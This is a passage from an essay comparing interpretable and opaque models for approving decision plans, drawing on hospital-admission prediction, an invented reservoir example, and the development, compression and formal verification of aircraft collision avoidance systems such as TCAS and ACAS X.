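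Evidence on medical histories is less stable. Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, predicted which older patients in Britain would need emergency admission to hospital within a year. They trained on 570,125 patients and tested on 63,347 others. Their deep network took account of the order and timing of medical events, while a logistic regression used only a list of conditions, medicines and personal details. These are the AUC scores:

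| Model | Cross-validation on the training patients | Separate test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.734 | 0.710 |
| Deep network | 0.712 | 0.702 |

The regression went from last place to first. Its score rose by 0.028, although the score had varied by only about 0.004 between rounds of cross-validation. Aslam and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer outcome when they fitted the final models, which may partly explain the rise. The result doesn't establish which method is best, but it gives no sign that using the order of events helped the network much. Aslam and colleagues limit their negative finding to this one network design. The regression also kept 548 inputs, so a person could recompute a score but could hardly hold the whole model in mind.

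None of these comparisons includes newer networks already trained on many other tables, such as TabPFN. Rudin's claim about structured data may need revising if such networks prove much better on the data behind a plan.

### Where deep networks are ahead

Weather forecasts matter directly to reservoir planning, and deep networks produce good ones. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) lists a forecast lead time of 6.5 days for the deep network GraphCast, against 5.2 for numerical weather prediction, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. No small table could do the job of either system, and an approver couldn't recompute either one's forecast, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy a transparent model gives up.

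An operator can use such a forecast without handing over the decision. The invented Bayesian network has a variable for the warning, and its table would work the same way whether the warning came from a person or a deep network. The operator would only need records of how often the warnings had been right.

Readable models can also perform much worse than deep networks in control. The distilled trees described earlier matched deep networks on simple tasks, but one earned 44% less reward than the network when it had to make a simulated robot run.

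Economists have measured what their own simple models miss. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A model's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive prediction that it captures, and a flexible machine-learning model often stands in for the best achievable prediction. Some economic models of how people value simple lotteries are nearly complete. In a study by Hirasawa and colleagues, by contrast, a standard model of how people play a repeated game was only about 30% complete. The researchers examined which inputs most affected the machine-learning models' predictions and found that players treated the available actions as two distinct classes. With this distinction added, the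 standard model predicted as well as the best machine-learning model. People can thus use an opaque model to find a variable that their readable model lacks.

### When lost accuracy changes the plan

A less accurate probability makes a plan worse only if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold, which in the invented one-storm reservoir means 0.2 or 0.6. If the true chance of high inflow is p, the extra cost of a wrong order is

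- 25 × (p − 0.6) for making a partial release when a full one is best
- 50 × (p − 0.2) for releasing nothing when a partial release is best

The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to its cost:

| Model's probability | True probability | Model's order | Best action | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | Partial | Partial | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.62 | Partial | Full | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | None | Partial | 2.5 |
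| 0.15 | 0.90 | None | Full | 42.5 |

An error of 30 percentage points adds nothing to the cost in the first row, while an error of 10 points adds 2.5 units in the third. AUC doesn't measure this difference, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks the cases. If a model halved all its probabilities, its AUC would stay the same, but a true 0.90 would become 0.45, and the operator would make a partial release instead of a full one, at an extra cost of 7.5 units.

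A model can also give the right orders with the wrong probabilities. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies networks with a single hidden layer that imitate decision trees. Such a tree divides its inputs into boxes and gives the same answer everywhere in a box. Kumar shows that a smooth score with a fixed cut-off can reproduce a box exactly. Making the score itself close to 1 inside the box and 0 outside is harder, because the score's complexity, by Kumar's measure, grows as the match gets sharper and would be infinite for an exact match.

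The theorem shows why matching another model's decisions isn't enough. If the approver of the invented reservoir gave floods more weight, the thresholds would fall. A model with good probabilities would still give the right orders, but one that could only tell which cases lay above 0.6 might not. The theorem doesn't show how much a plan loses when a tree replaces a deep network, because it is about networks that copy trees.

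### The price in the invented reservoir

Suppose a deep network for the invented reservoir also uses rainfall radar, which the operator's tables leave out. When there is a warning and the soil is saturated, the radar separates the cases into two equally common groups, with a 0.90 chance of high inflow in one and 0.241 in the other. The average is 0.571, the same as the Bayesian network's estimate, so that estimate is right on average, as it was with the upstream gauge.

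| Radar reading | Chance of high inflow | Cost of the Bayesian network's order | Cost of the deep network's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.90 | 37.0 (partial) | 29.5 (full) |
| Low | 0.241 | 17.2 (partial) | 17.2 (partial) |
| Average | 0.571 | 27.1 | 23.4 |

Following the transparent model loses an extra 3.75 units per event. The whole difference comes from high readings, because a low reading leads to a partial release under both models.

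Only 17% of storms bring both a warning and saturated soil. If the radar made no difference in the other storms, using the Bayesian network instead of the deep network would raise the expected cost by 0.64 units per storm. An operator without a forecast or soil measurement would have an expected cost of 17.2, which the Bayesian network reduces to 14.9 and the deep network to 14.3. The Bayesian network would be 78% complete by Liang's measure if that measure were applied to costs instead of errors.

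These figures assume that the deep network works as intended. Suppose an unnoticed fault sometimes makes it order no release after a warning on saturated soil, which has an expected cost of 45.6. If f is the share of such events with a fault, the two plans cost the same when

(1 − f) × 23.4 + f × 45.6 = 27.1

which gives f = 0.17. The deep network's advantage is gone once the fault occurs in about 17% of these events.

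The kind of fault matters as much as its frequency. If the network's fault always caused a full release, it would have to occur in 84% of these events to cancel the advantage, because a full release is on average only 0.7 units worse than a partial one.

The operator can use the Bayesian network to guard against the more damaging fault. Her tables give strong evidence against releasing nothing, so she could refuse that order and make a partial release instead. The combination would then do at least as well as the Bayesian network alone, however often this fault occurred. Lukas recommends a similar safeguard, in which a small readable model runs alongside a complex one and halts the system when their outputs differ greatly. For a reservoir, however, halting could mean that no water leaves the lake, which the operator needs to avoid, so the safeguard has to include a safe order to fall back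 on.

If records exist for both radar groups, she can avoid the extra cost by adding the radar reading to the Bayesian network. Her plan would then also cost 23.4. The inflow table would have twice as many rows. If a deep network had to classify the radar images as "high" or "low", that step would remain opaque, but an approver could check the readings against the inflows that followed.

### Calibration

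A model is well calibrated if the events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. One test fits the line

log-odds of what happens = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

The ideal slope b is 1. A smaller slope usually means the predictions are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. In the study of hospital admissions, Aslam and colleagues found slopes of 0.817 for the regression, 0.759 for the random forest and 0.391 for the deep network, even after a standard correction.

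A slope of 0.391 could lead to costly mistakes at the invented reservoir. If a is zero, a predicted chance of 10% corresponds to a true chance of 30%. An operator who took the prediction at face value would release nothing, at an extra cost of 4.9 units. With a slope of 0.817, the true chance would be 14%, and releasing nothing would still be right. With the slope of 0.391, the network would also have to predict more than 74% before the true chance exceeded the 60% that makes a full release worthwhile.

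The deep network did better on another measure in the study, expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual rates. Its error was 0.008, compared with 0.013 for the regression. Both results can be true if most patients' predictions fall in the middle range, where the network is accurate, and few are extreme. An operator should look at the predictions closest to her thresholds instead of relying on either summary.

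Poor calibration is often easy to correct, since a formula can adjust the probabilities without changing the model. But here the network's calibration slope was still poor after the first correction, and a more flexible correction became unstable for predictions above 0.5. Corrections also rely on past records, so they may stop working when conditions change.

### When conditions change

Lukas argues that simple models are safer in fields where conditions keep changing, such as medicine and finance. He compared simple and complex models in ten such fields and reports that the simple ones won in eight. He usually counted the model whose score had fallen less as the winner, even if the other model still predicted better.

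For example, Lukas tested two models that predict deaths in intensive care. A neural network scored 0.954 on the years it was trained on and 0.760 on later ones, while a logistic regression went from 0.733 to 0.739. The network was ahead in both later periods, so it would still have given a hospital better predictions, although Lukas counts the result as a win for the regression. Some of the network's decline may have been ordinary overfitting, since its first score came from the training years.

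Under the changed conditions, the simple models scored better in six fields and worse in three, with one tie. Lukas chose fields that already had a published comparison of this kind, and accepts that this leaves out fields where complex models clearly win. He argues that publication bias probably favours complex models, which would make his result stronger. He also calls the review exploratory. Some of the complex rivals, such as COMPAS and a formula for choosing investments, weren't deep networks. The review supports the view that a complex model's advantage often shrinks when conditions change, but the 80% figure gives too strong an impression.

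The size of the drop in performance still matters to an approver. If she accepted the intensive-care network because of its score of 0.954, she would expect much better performance than it later achieved, whereas the regression did about as well later as it had at first.

Liang reports a clearer reversal in work by Andrews and colleagues on how people value risky choices. Opaque models predicted better than economic ones within a single dataset, but worse when trained on one dataset and tested on another. The economic models had the advantage when the new data contained different lotteries and the models had to extrapolate.

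Lukas suggests comparing a simple and a complex model on data from changed conditions, and adopting the complex one only if it does significantly better. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing opaque models report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. For a numerical plan, both comparisons should use the expected cost of the resulting orders, because a more accurate model may still produce the same orders.

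Another advantage of a transparent model is that people can correct it directly when they know what has changed. Suppose the town in the invented example builds a flood wall that halves the chance of a flood in every case. The operator halves three entries in her table and recalculates. After a warning on saturated soil, a partial release now costs 18.6. The deep network has not been retrained to account for the wall, so it still selects a full release when the radar reading is high and a partial one when it is low, at an average cost of 20.4. The network was 3.75 units better before the wall was built and is now 1.9 units worse. Retraining would put it 2.0 units ahead again, but somebody would first have to realise that its choices were out of date.

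## Aircraft collision avoidance as rules, as a table and as a neural network

Engineers have written the same kind of aircraft collision avoidance plan in three forms: readable rules, a table computed from a transparent model, and a deep network. The plan covers roughly the last minute before two aircraft might collide. A computer on board tells the pilots whether to manoeuvre and by how much, for example to descend at 1,500 feet a minute. The plan must include an instruction for every situation, so it is a policy.

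### Rules that people can read

After midair collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. Large passenger and cargo aircraft now carry it worldwide.

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its logic. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines at constant speed. If the time to their closest approach and the predicted distance between them are both small enough, it warns the pilots. If the danger is serious, it also orders a vertical manoeuvre, which it chooses in two steps:

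1. It works out where the aircraft would be if the pilot waited five seconds and then made a standard climb, and does the same for a standard descent. It chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft, called the intruder.
2. It tests each order available in that direction and chooses the mildest one that leaves enough distance.

In their example, the required distance is 400 feet and the chosen direction is down. The available orders are to limit the climb to 500 feet a minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet a minute or descend at 2,500. TCAS orders the descent at 1,500 because it is the mildest order that leaves 400 feet. That reason explains to an approver both why TCAS chose this number and why it did not choose a gentler order.

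Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions.

The explanation of an order depends on its assumptions, including that the pilot obeys after five seconds. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS ordered one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew ordered to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, say that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one crew was not complying and reversing its order to the other. The rules at the time did not allow that reversal, but engineers later modified TCAS for this situation.

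TCAS also alerts pilots when nothing is wrong. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that more than 80% of its recorded alerts in the United States happened during normal operations. About half came from aircraft that were properly passing 500 feet above or below each other under visual rules. Frequent false alarms distract pilots and make them less likely to trust real alerts.

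Fixing this by changing the rules proved very hard. The two steps above simplify the full logic, which has many more rules and settings to handle sensor errors, slow pilots, several intruders at once, and orders that need strengthening or reversing. Changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict. Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes, yet it took nearly six years to develop and validate.

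TCAS is a transparent model, but an approver can't tell from reading one of its rules how many collisions it prevents or how many false alarms it causes. Engineers had to test the whole system to find that out, and test it again after every change.

### A table computed from a model

In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its designers don't write rules for when to climb or descend. They describe how aircraft and pilots behave and what each result costs, and a computer works out the orders. The description is a Markov decision process, like the one for the two-day reservoir. The version that gives vertical orders has these parts:

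| Part of the model | Contents |
|---|---|
| State | The difference in altitude, each aircraft's rate of climb, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous order |
| Actions | The available orders, including no order |
| Uncertainty | Random accelerations of the aircraft and a random delay before the pilot responds |
| Costs | A large cost for a near collision, and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an order |

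A near collision means that the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Vertical orders don't control the horizontal geometry, so the state represents all of it as a single countdown, which keeps the problem small enough to solve.

The model draws the intruder's accelerations from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so small changes are more likely than large ones, and upward and downward changes are equally likely. The pilot's delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each second. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, but about a third of pilots would take longer than that (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). TCAS does not account for these late responses. A geometric delay also simplifies computation, because the state need not record how long the pilot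 has already waited.

Early versions of this approach assumed a predictable pilot. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that the orders can become less safe when real pilots depart from that assumption, and extended the method to random responses.

The computer solves the model backwards from the moment of possible collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the problem may need up to 10 million states, but that solving it took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer. The resulting table, about 300 megabytes, holds the expected cost of each order in each state.

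In flight, the system looks up the costs once a second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it represents the situation as a set of possible states sᵢ with probabilities b(sᵢ). The expected cost of an order a is then

Σ b(sᵢ) × C(sᵢ, a)

where C is the cost in the table, and the system gives the order with the lowest total. It can add further costs at this point, for example to discourage descents near the ground. It can also rule out orders that conflict with the other aircraft's. If both aircraft have such a system, one chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other then chooses from the orders that remain.

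Reading the millions of entries in the ACAS X table would explain little, and nobody could approve the system that way. In a simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues use as an illustration, an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, 200 feet below a level intruder, with 20 seconds until their closest approach. The best order is to descend, even though the climbing aircraft would pass about 300 feet above the intruder if neither changed course. The table shows that descending has a lower expected cost, but not which possible accelerations or delays account for the difference.

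An approver can examine the model that produced the table more easily than the table itself, because the model has few variables and its assumptions fit on a page. Another team can also solve the model again to check the table. If the approver thinks pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes, she can ask for a new table computed with a longer delay and see which orders change. The computation shows that the table is the best plan under the model, to the precision of the grid. She still has to judge whether the model describes real aircraft and whether its costs are right.

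### Why the plan sometimes stays silent

Maps of the best advisory in simplified versions of ACAS X contain two regions that look like mistakes, because the system gives no advisory there even though a collision may be close.

One region covers roughly the last five seconds, when neither a climb nor a descent can move the aircraft far enough to avoid the intruder. An order would add the cost of an alert without preventing a near collision, so giving no order has the lowest cost. The reasoning is the same as for the cost-loss ratio. With invented costs of 1,000 for a near collision and 10 for an alert, an order would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. An approver who dislikes the silence can ask how sure the engineers are that a late manoeuvre would reduce the chance by less than that.

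The other region appears earlier, when both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude. The intruder may drift up or down, so an immediate climb could lead into its path. Waiting a few seconds shows which way it is going.

With the same invented costs, suppose that an immediate order to climb would leave a 2% chance of a near collision. Its expected cost is 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30. Suppose also that if the system waits five seconds, half of intruders will have drifted clear, and an order in the right direction will leave a 1% chance for the rest. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10. A delayed order works less well as the collision gets closer. If the delayed order left a 10% chance, waiting would cost 0.5 × (10 + 100) = 55, and an immediate climb that still cost 30 would be better.

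These explanations come from the costs and the uncertainty in the model. Someone with only the map might reasonably mistake both regions for faults and ask engineers to remove them.

### Bayesian networks that test the plan

A plan can be the best one under its model and still fail in real traffic, so engineers test it on large numbers of simulated encounters between aircraft. Bayesian networks generate these encounters. The plan itself comes from the Markov decision process, and the Bayesian networks neither compute it nor explain its orders.

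Katz and colleagues describe encounter models that typically consist of two networks. One gives the probabilities of the starting situation, such as the aircraft's altitudes and speeds. The other is a dynamic Bayesian network, which gives the probabilities of each variable's next value based on the current values. Researchers learned both the probabilities and which variables depend on which from radar data, in one case nine months of tracks over much of the continental United States. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that sampled altitude and speed independently would produce encounters that rarely happen.

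To create an encounter, a program draws a starting situation from one network and uses the other to move the aircraft forward step by step. It runs the same encounter with and without the collision avoidance system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

Near collisions are so rare that simple sampling can take too long. If one encounter in a billion ended in a near collision, the program would have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate the risk. Engineers can instead generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and give each one less weight in the result, so that an encounter simulated at a hundred times its real frequency gets a hundredth of the weight. Another method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely ways the system could fail, which gives the designers particular cases to examine.

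Holland and colleagues compared the two systems on millions of simulated encounters. The risk ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. Near collisions that the system itself caused fell by half, from 1.62% to 0.81% on the same scale. A risk ratio of 3.60% means TCAS reduced the risk by a factor of about 28, between the earlier estimates of 8 and 62. Such figures depend on the encounters, equipment and pilots simulated, so comparing the two systems is more informative than either number alone.

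To compare alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded around busy American airports. ACAS X gave 28% fewer orders to climb or descend, the most disruptive kind, than TCAS. The reduction in all alerts is 59% in the paper's summary but 50% in its detailed results. The true reduction may be smaller, because the recordings came from a programme that monitors TCAS orders and so probably leave out encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted.

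The designers also used these tests to improve the system, producing nine versions over 15 months. The first three gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more orders to climb or descend, so the team raised the penalty for alerts and added one for orders that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing. The final scores somewhat favour ACAS X because the team kept adjusting it in response to the same kinds of test. A separate European encounter model provided an additional check on safety.

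The adjustments also affect what the costs mean. In the invented reservoir, counting a flood as 100 units is a claim about how bad a flood is, and an approver can dispute it. The ACAS X team chose costs partly because they produced the behaviour it wanted. An approver therefore has to judge the plan by whether the resulting balance of collisions, alerts and reversals is acceptable, not by whether reversing an order is as bad as its cost implies.

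### Flight tests and approval

Flight tests can't measure the collision risk directly because collisions are so rare. In two major tests of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, the ACAS X team kept the aircraft safely apart in all 279 scripted encounters, but that is far too few to estimate the risk. The team used the flights to check its simulators against real aircraft, get pilots' opinions of the alerts, and find faults. It then flew the system across the United States for nine months in ordinary operations and found that the traffic warnings and the software that tracks other aircraft still needed changes.

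To approve a collision avoidance system, committees of RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe first agree on a technical standard. The committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The system's designers report their safety and alert figures to these committees, and other groups often evaluate the system independently. The TCAS standard contains its rules in pseudocode, whereas the ACAS Xa standard contains computer code. Regulators then issue instructions to manufacturers, who have to show that their equipment and its installation comply. By October 2025, RTCA had revised its ACAS Xa standard as DO-385A, and the FAA had issued a technical order, TSO-C219, for equipment built to the standard.

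Regulators thus accepted a plan that nobody can read from beginning to end. To judge it, they had the model's assumptions, simulations using a different traffic model, flight tests, and years of scrutiny by the people who would have to use it. Katz and colleagues call the move from explicit rules to an optimised table a significant step towards accepting more complex decision systems.

The table is also easier to change than the rules were. The designers alter the model or the costs, compute a new table, and send it to aircraft without rewriting the software that looks up the orders. They still have to repeat the simulations, because the new table may give different orders in situations they didn't mean to change.

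### Compressing the table into a network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Its table for turns needs more variables, including the distance to the intruder, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft, and the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers removed states where the table's values changed smoothly, which made it 180 times smaller. The smaller table still had 120 million states and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft.

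Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a deep network to imitate this table in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). The network took up 2.4 megabytes, and its order differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed in more than 6%, so for this plan the more readable kind of surrogate was larger and less faithful.

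The training had to preserve the ranking of the orders as well as their scores, because in many states the best two orders score almost the same and a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they made the best order look worse or another order look better. The network kept the table's turns in 90–94% of cases with this penalty, compared with only 72–74% with an ordinary penalty for squared error.

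Training the network to output only the best order would have been easier, but ACAS Xu needs a score for each order so that it can average over uncertain states and combine the threats from several intruders.

A disagreement in 2.02% of states still amounts to about 2.4 million states. As with the reservoir's surrogates, the percentage doesn't show how much harm the differences do, so Julian and colleagues simulated flights. One large network did slightly better than the table but took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous order and time to loss of vertical separation. They tested these on 10 million encounters, after revising the table to fix a problem with interrupted alerts:

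| Result per encounter | Revised table | First set of small networks | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collision | 0.0147% | 0.0185% | 0.0145% |
| Alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Reversed order | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Interrupted alert | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near collisions than the table, partly because ACAS Xu adjusts the scores during flight, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. The special training penalty had widened the gap between the networks' score for the best order and their scores for the others, so adjustments that changed the table's orders often didn't change the networks'. Julian and colleagues trained the final set on the orders that the table gives after those adjustments.

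The final networks had about as many near collisions as the table. If every encounter counted equally, the difference would be only 21 in 10 million, too small to show that the networks are safer. They did avoid some near collisions that the table did not, in one case by giving an alert seven seconds earlier. Julian and colleagues attribute such gains to the networks' smooth transition between the table's grid points. The model doesn't justify orders that differ from the table's, however, so the evidence for those orders comes from the simulations.

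### What proofs about the networks cover

Simulations test a finite number of situations, and a network might give a bad order in one that nobody tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can check infinitely many situations at once. The user states a property, such as "if the intruder is close and approaching from the left, the network orders a strong right turn", and the program searches for an input that violates it. The program finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

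This is possible because these networks are linear over any range of inputs where the same units output zero, and computers solve linear equations easily. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero units, far too many to try. *Reluplex* reduces the work by leaving most units undecided and splitting the problem into cases only when necessary.

The team tested ten properties on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, although most properties applied to only some of them:

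- Two properties said that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Both held in all 42 networks tested.
- The strong right turn held in the one network tested, as did three other properties that each concerned a single network.
- A limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow held in 41 networks. The program ran out of time on the other four.
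- A rule that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice in similar conditions failed in 35 of 36 networks.
- A rule against strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically remained undecided.
- A limit on which orders may follow a weak left turn failed, on an input where the network disagreed with the table.

The team planned to correct the last failure by retraining, but decided that the 35 failures were acceptable because the networks tend to continue the previous order even when the intruder is far away. A proof therefore depends on someone choosing the right property, and here the engineers revised their judgement after seeing the result. The program also uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and *Reluplex* acknowledges that the safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee correct answers.

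Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "sanity checks" because a sensible order at one moment doesn't ensure that the aircraft stay apart. They studied whole encounters instead. ACAS Xu was not fully public, so they built two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, whose networks gave the same order as the table 94.9% and 97.9% of the time, respectively.

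Their method divides the possible situations into small cells and finds every order the network might give in each. It then works out every cell the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeats this until a near collision becomes possible or no new cells appear. If it runs out of new cells first, the network is safe under the assumed limits on how the aircraft move. This conclusion doesn't depend on the table, so it would hold even where the network's orders differ from the table's.

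Those limits have to be tighter than the random accelerations used to compute the plan, because the method counts a near collision as possible however unlikely it is. For VerticalCAS, with an intruder in level flight, the proof succeeded when the accelerations differed from their expected values by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. The failure doesn't prove that the network is unsafe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

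Adding a three-second delay before the pilot responds revealed a more useful problem. The network could order a descent, switch to a climb because the aircraft was still climbing under an earlier order, and keep reversing until a near collision became possible. Blocking a second reversal removed the problem. An approver would want to know about this even if she had no interest in proofs, because she would learn of a specific fault, the condition that causes it, and a remedy. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to random motion. Its method calculates an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe result, so a very unlikely near collision no longer counts as a complete failure.

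### Safety Nets

Another approach is to make the network match the table exactly. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) study a network combined with a small lookup table. After training, a program runs the network on every point of the original table's grid and stores the correct order wherever the network gets it wrong. In operation, the system checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it.

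They built Safety Nets for versions of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. In the designs that they recommend, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries:

| System | Correct without the list | Size of networks | Size of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Together, the network and the list match the table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this helps with certification. Draft guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks developers to put a limit on how wrong a network could be on inputs outside its training data, but statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A Safety Net is tested at every grid point, so its error on the grid is known to be zero even if the network is poor, although a poorer network needs a longer list.

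The memory saving is smaller than the paper suggests. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB that the larger ACAS Xu table would need. Julian and Kochenderfer's tables for the simplified systems were much smaller, at 40.6 megabytes for HorizontalCAS and 1.22 gigabytes for VerticalCAS, so the actual reduction is five- to ninefold. Those tables also hold a score for every order, while these Safety Nets return only the best one. A plain list with one byte for the best order at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could reduce the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB, but they have not built that version.

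The guarantee also covers only the grid points. An aircraft is almost never exactly at one, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest point. A system that stores only the best order can't blend the scores of neighbouring points or average over uncertain states, as the original table-based systems can. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier hybrid by Damour and colleagues that checked whole regions between grid points, but only for one time value and one pair of speeds. The full standards cover far more situations than the simplified systems, and Christensen and colleagues say the sizes they report should not be taken as estimates for a certified ACAS X.

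A Safety Net justifies only the match between the network and the table. The reasons for trusting an order still come from the model that produced the table and from tests of the table in simulated traffic. A network that matched its table perfectly would also copy the table's faults. For example, with the first ACAS Xu table that Julian and colleagues received, the system too often declared an encounter over and then had to alert the pilot again, so they used a revised table.

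## Justifying a plan by its record instead of its reasons

An approver who cannot check the reasons for a plan may still accept it because similar plans have worked. Aviation regulators relied partly on such evidence when they approved a collision avoidance table that nobody could read in full. Some philosophers argue that a good record can justify a plan without any account of its reasons and is often better evidence than an explanation.

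### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex London made this case in 2019. He traces the demand for explanations to fields such as structural engineering, where experts understand causes well enough to say why an arch will bear a given load. Doctors seldom understand a disease that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they were still unsure how it worked.

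Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the participants who took them had more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

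London concludes that when people know little about causes, a careful test of whether something works is more trustworthy than a theory of why it should work. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler will miss some diseases, so it needs evidence that simplicity benefits patients enough to make up for this.

He doesn't think accuracy on past records is enough. He argues that a hospital should use an opaque system only for the task on which somebody has tested it, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards. In his view, the pneumonia model's low scores for asthma patients were correct under standard care, but using them for a different decision would have been a mistake. He adds that a readable model can encourage this mistake, because people who can see an association are tempted to treat it as a cause.

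The comparison with drugs has limits. A tablet contains the same compound for every patient, but a policy gives different orders in different situations, so its success in ordinary storms is weak evidence about its orders in a rare one. Also, a doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still say why she chose it over another painkiller. The medical cases show that a treatment can be justified without a known mechanism, but they give less support to choosing one dose over another without a reason.

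### Reliabilism

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 under the name "computational reliabilism", and Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended it to medical algorithms. Evidence that a system is reliable includes tests of the software and its results, checks that small changes don't overturn those results, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

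These grounds include much more than a count of successes. An expert who judges whether a simulated river behaves plausibly is using knowledge of rivers, so a reliabilist can accept some of the same evidence as an approver who wants reasons. Durán and Jongsma also distinguish whether a result is trustworthy from whether a doctor should act on it.

A known difficulty for reliabilism is defining the process. A deep network might be reliable over all storms but unreliable for storms on saturated soil, and today's order belongs to both classes. The approver will want the record for the class that most resembles today's situation, but a narrower class has fewer past cases.

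### How long a clean record has to be

A plan's record supports using it again only if the record contains enough comparable cases, people can observe how those cases turned out, and conditions stay the same.

The number of cases can be calculated. If a plan fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

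(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit means that if the failure rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the plan has a 95% chance of being safe.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
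|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

By this rule, the 279 successful flight tests of ACAS Xa would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.1%, even if they had been a random sample of real encounters.

The rule is less useful when a good plan often ends badly. In the invented reservoir, an operator who follows the best policy given the forecast and her soil measurement will still see a flood in about 8% of storms. A single flood is not evidence of a bad plan, then, and a year without one is little evidence of a good plan. The approver has to compare average costs, which vary a lot by chance because each flood costs 100 units.

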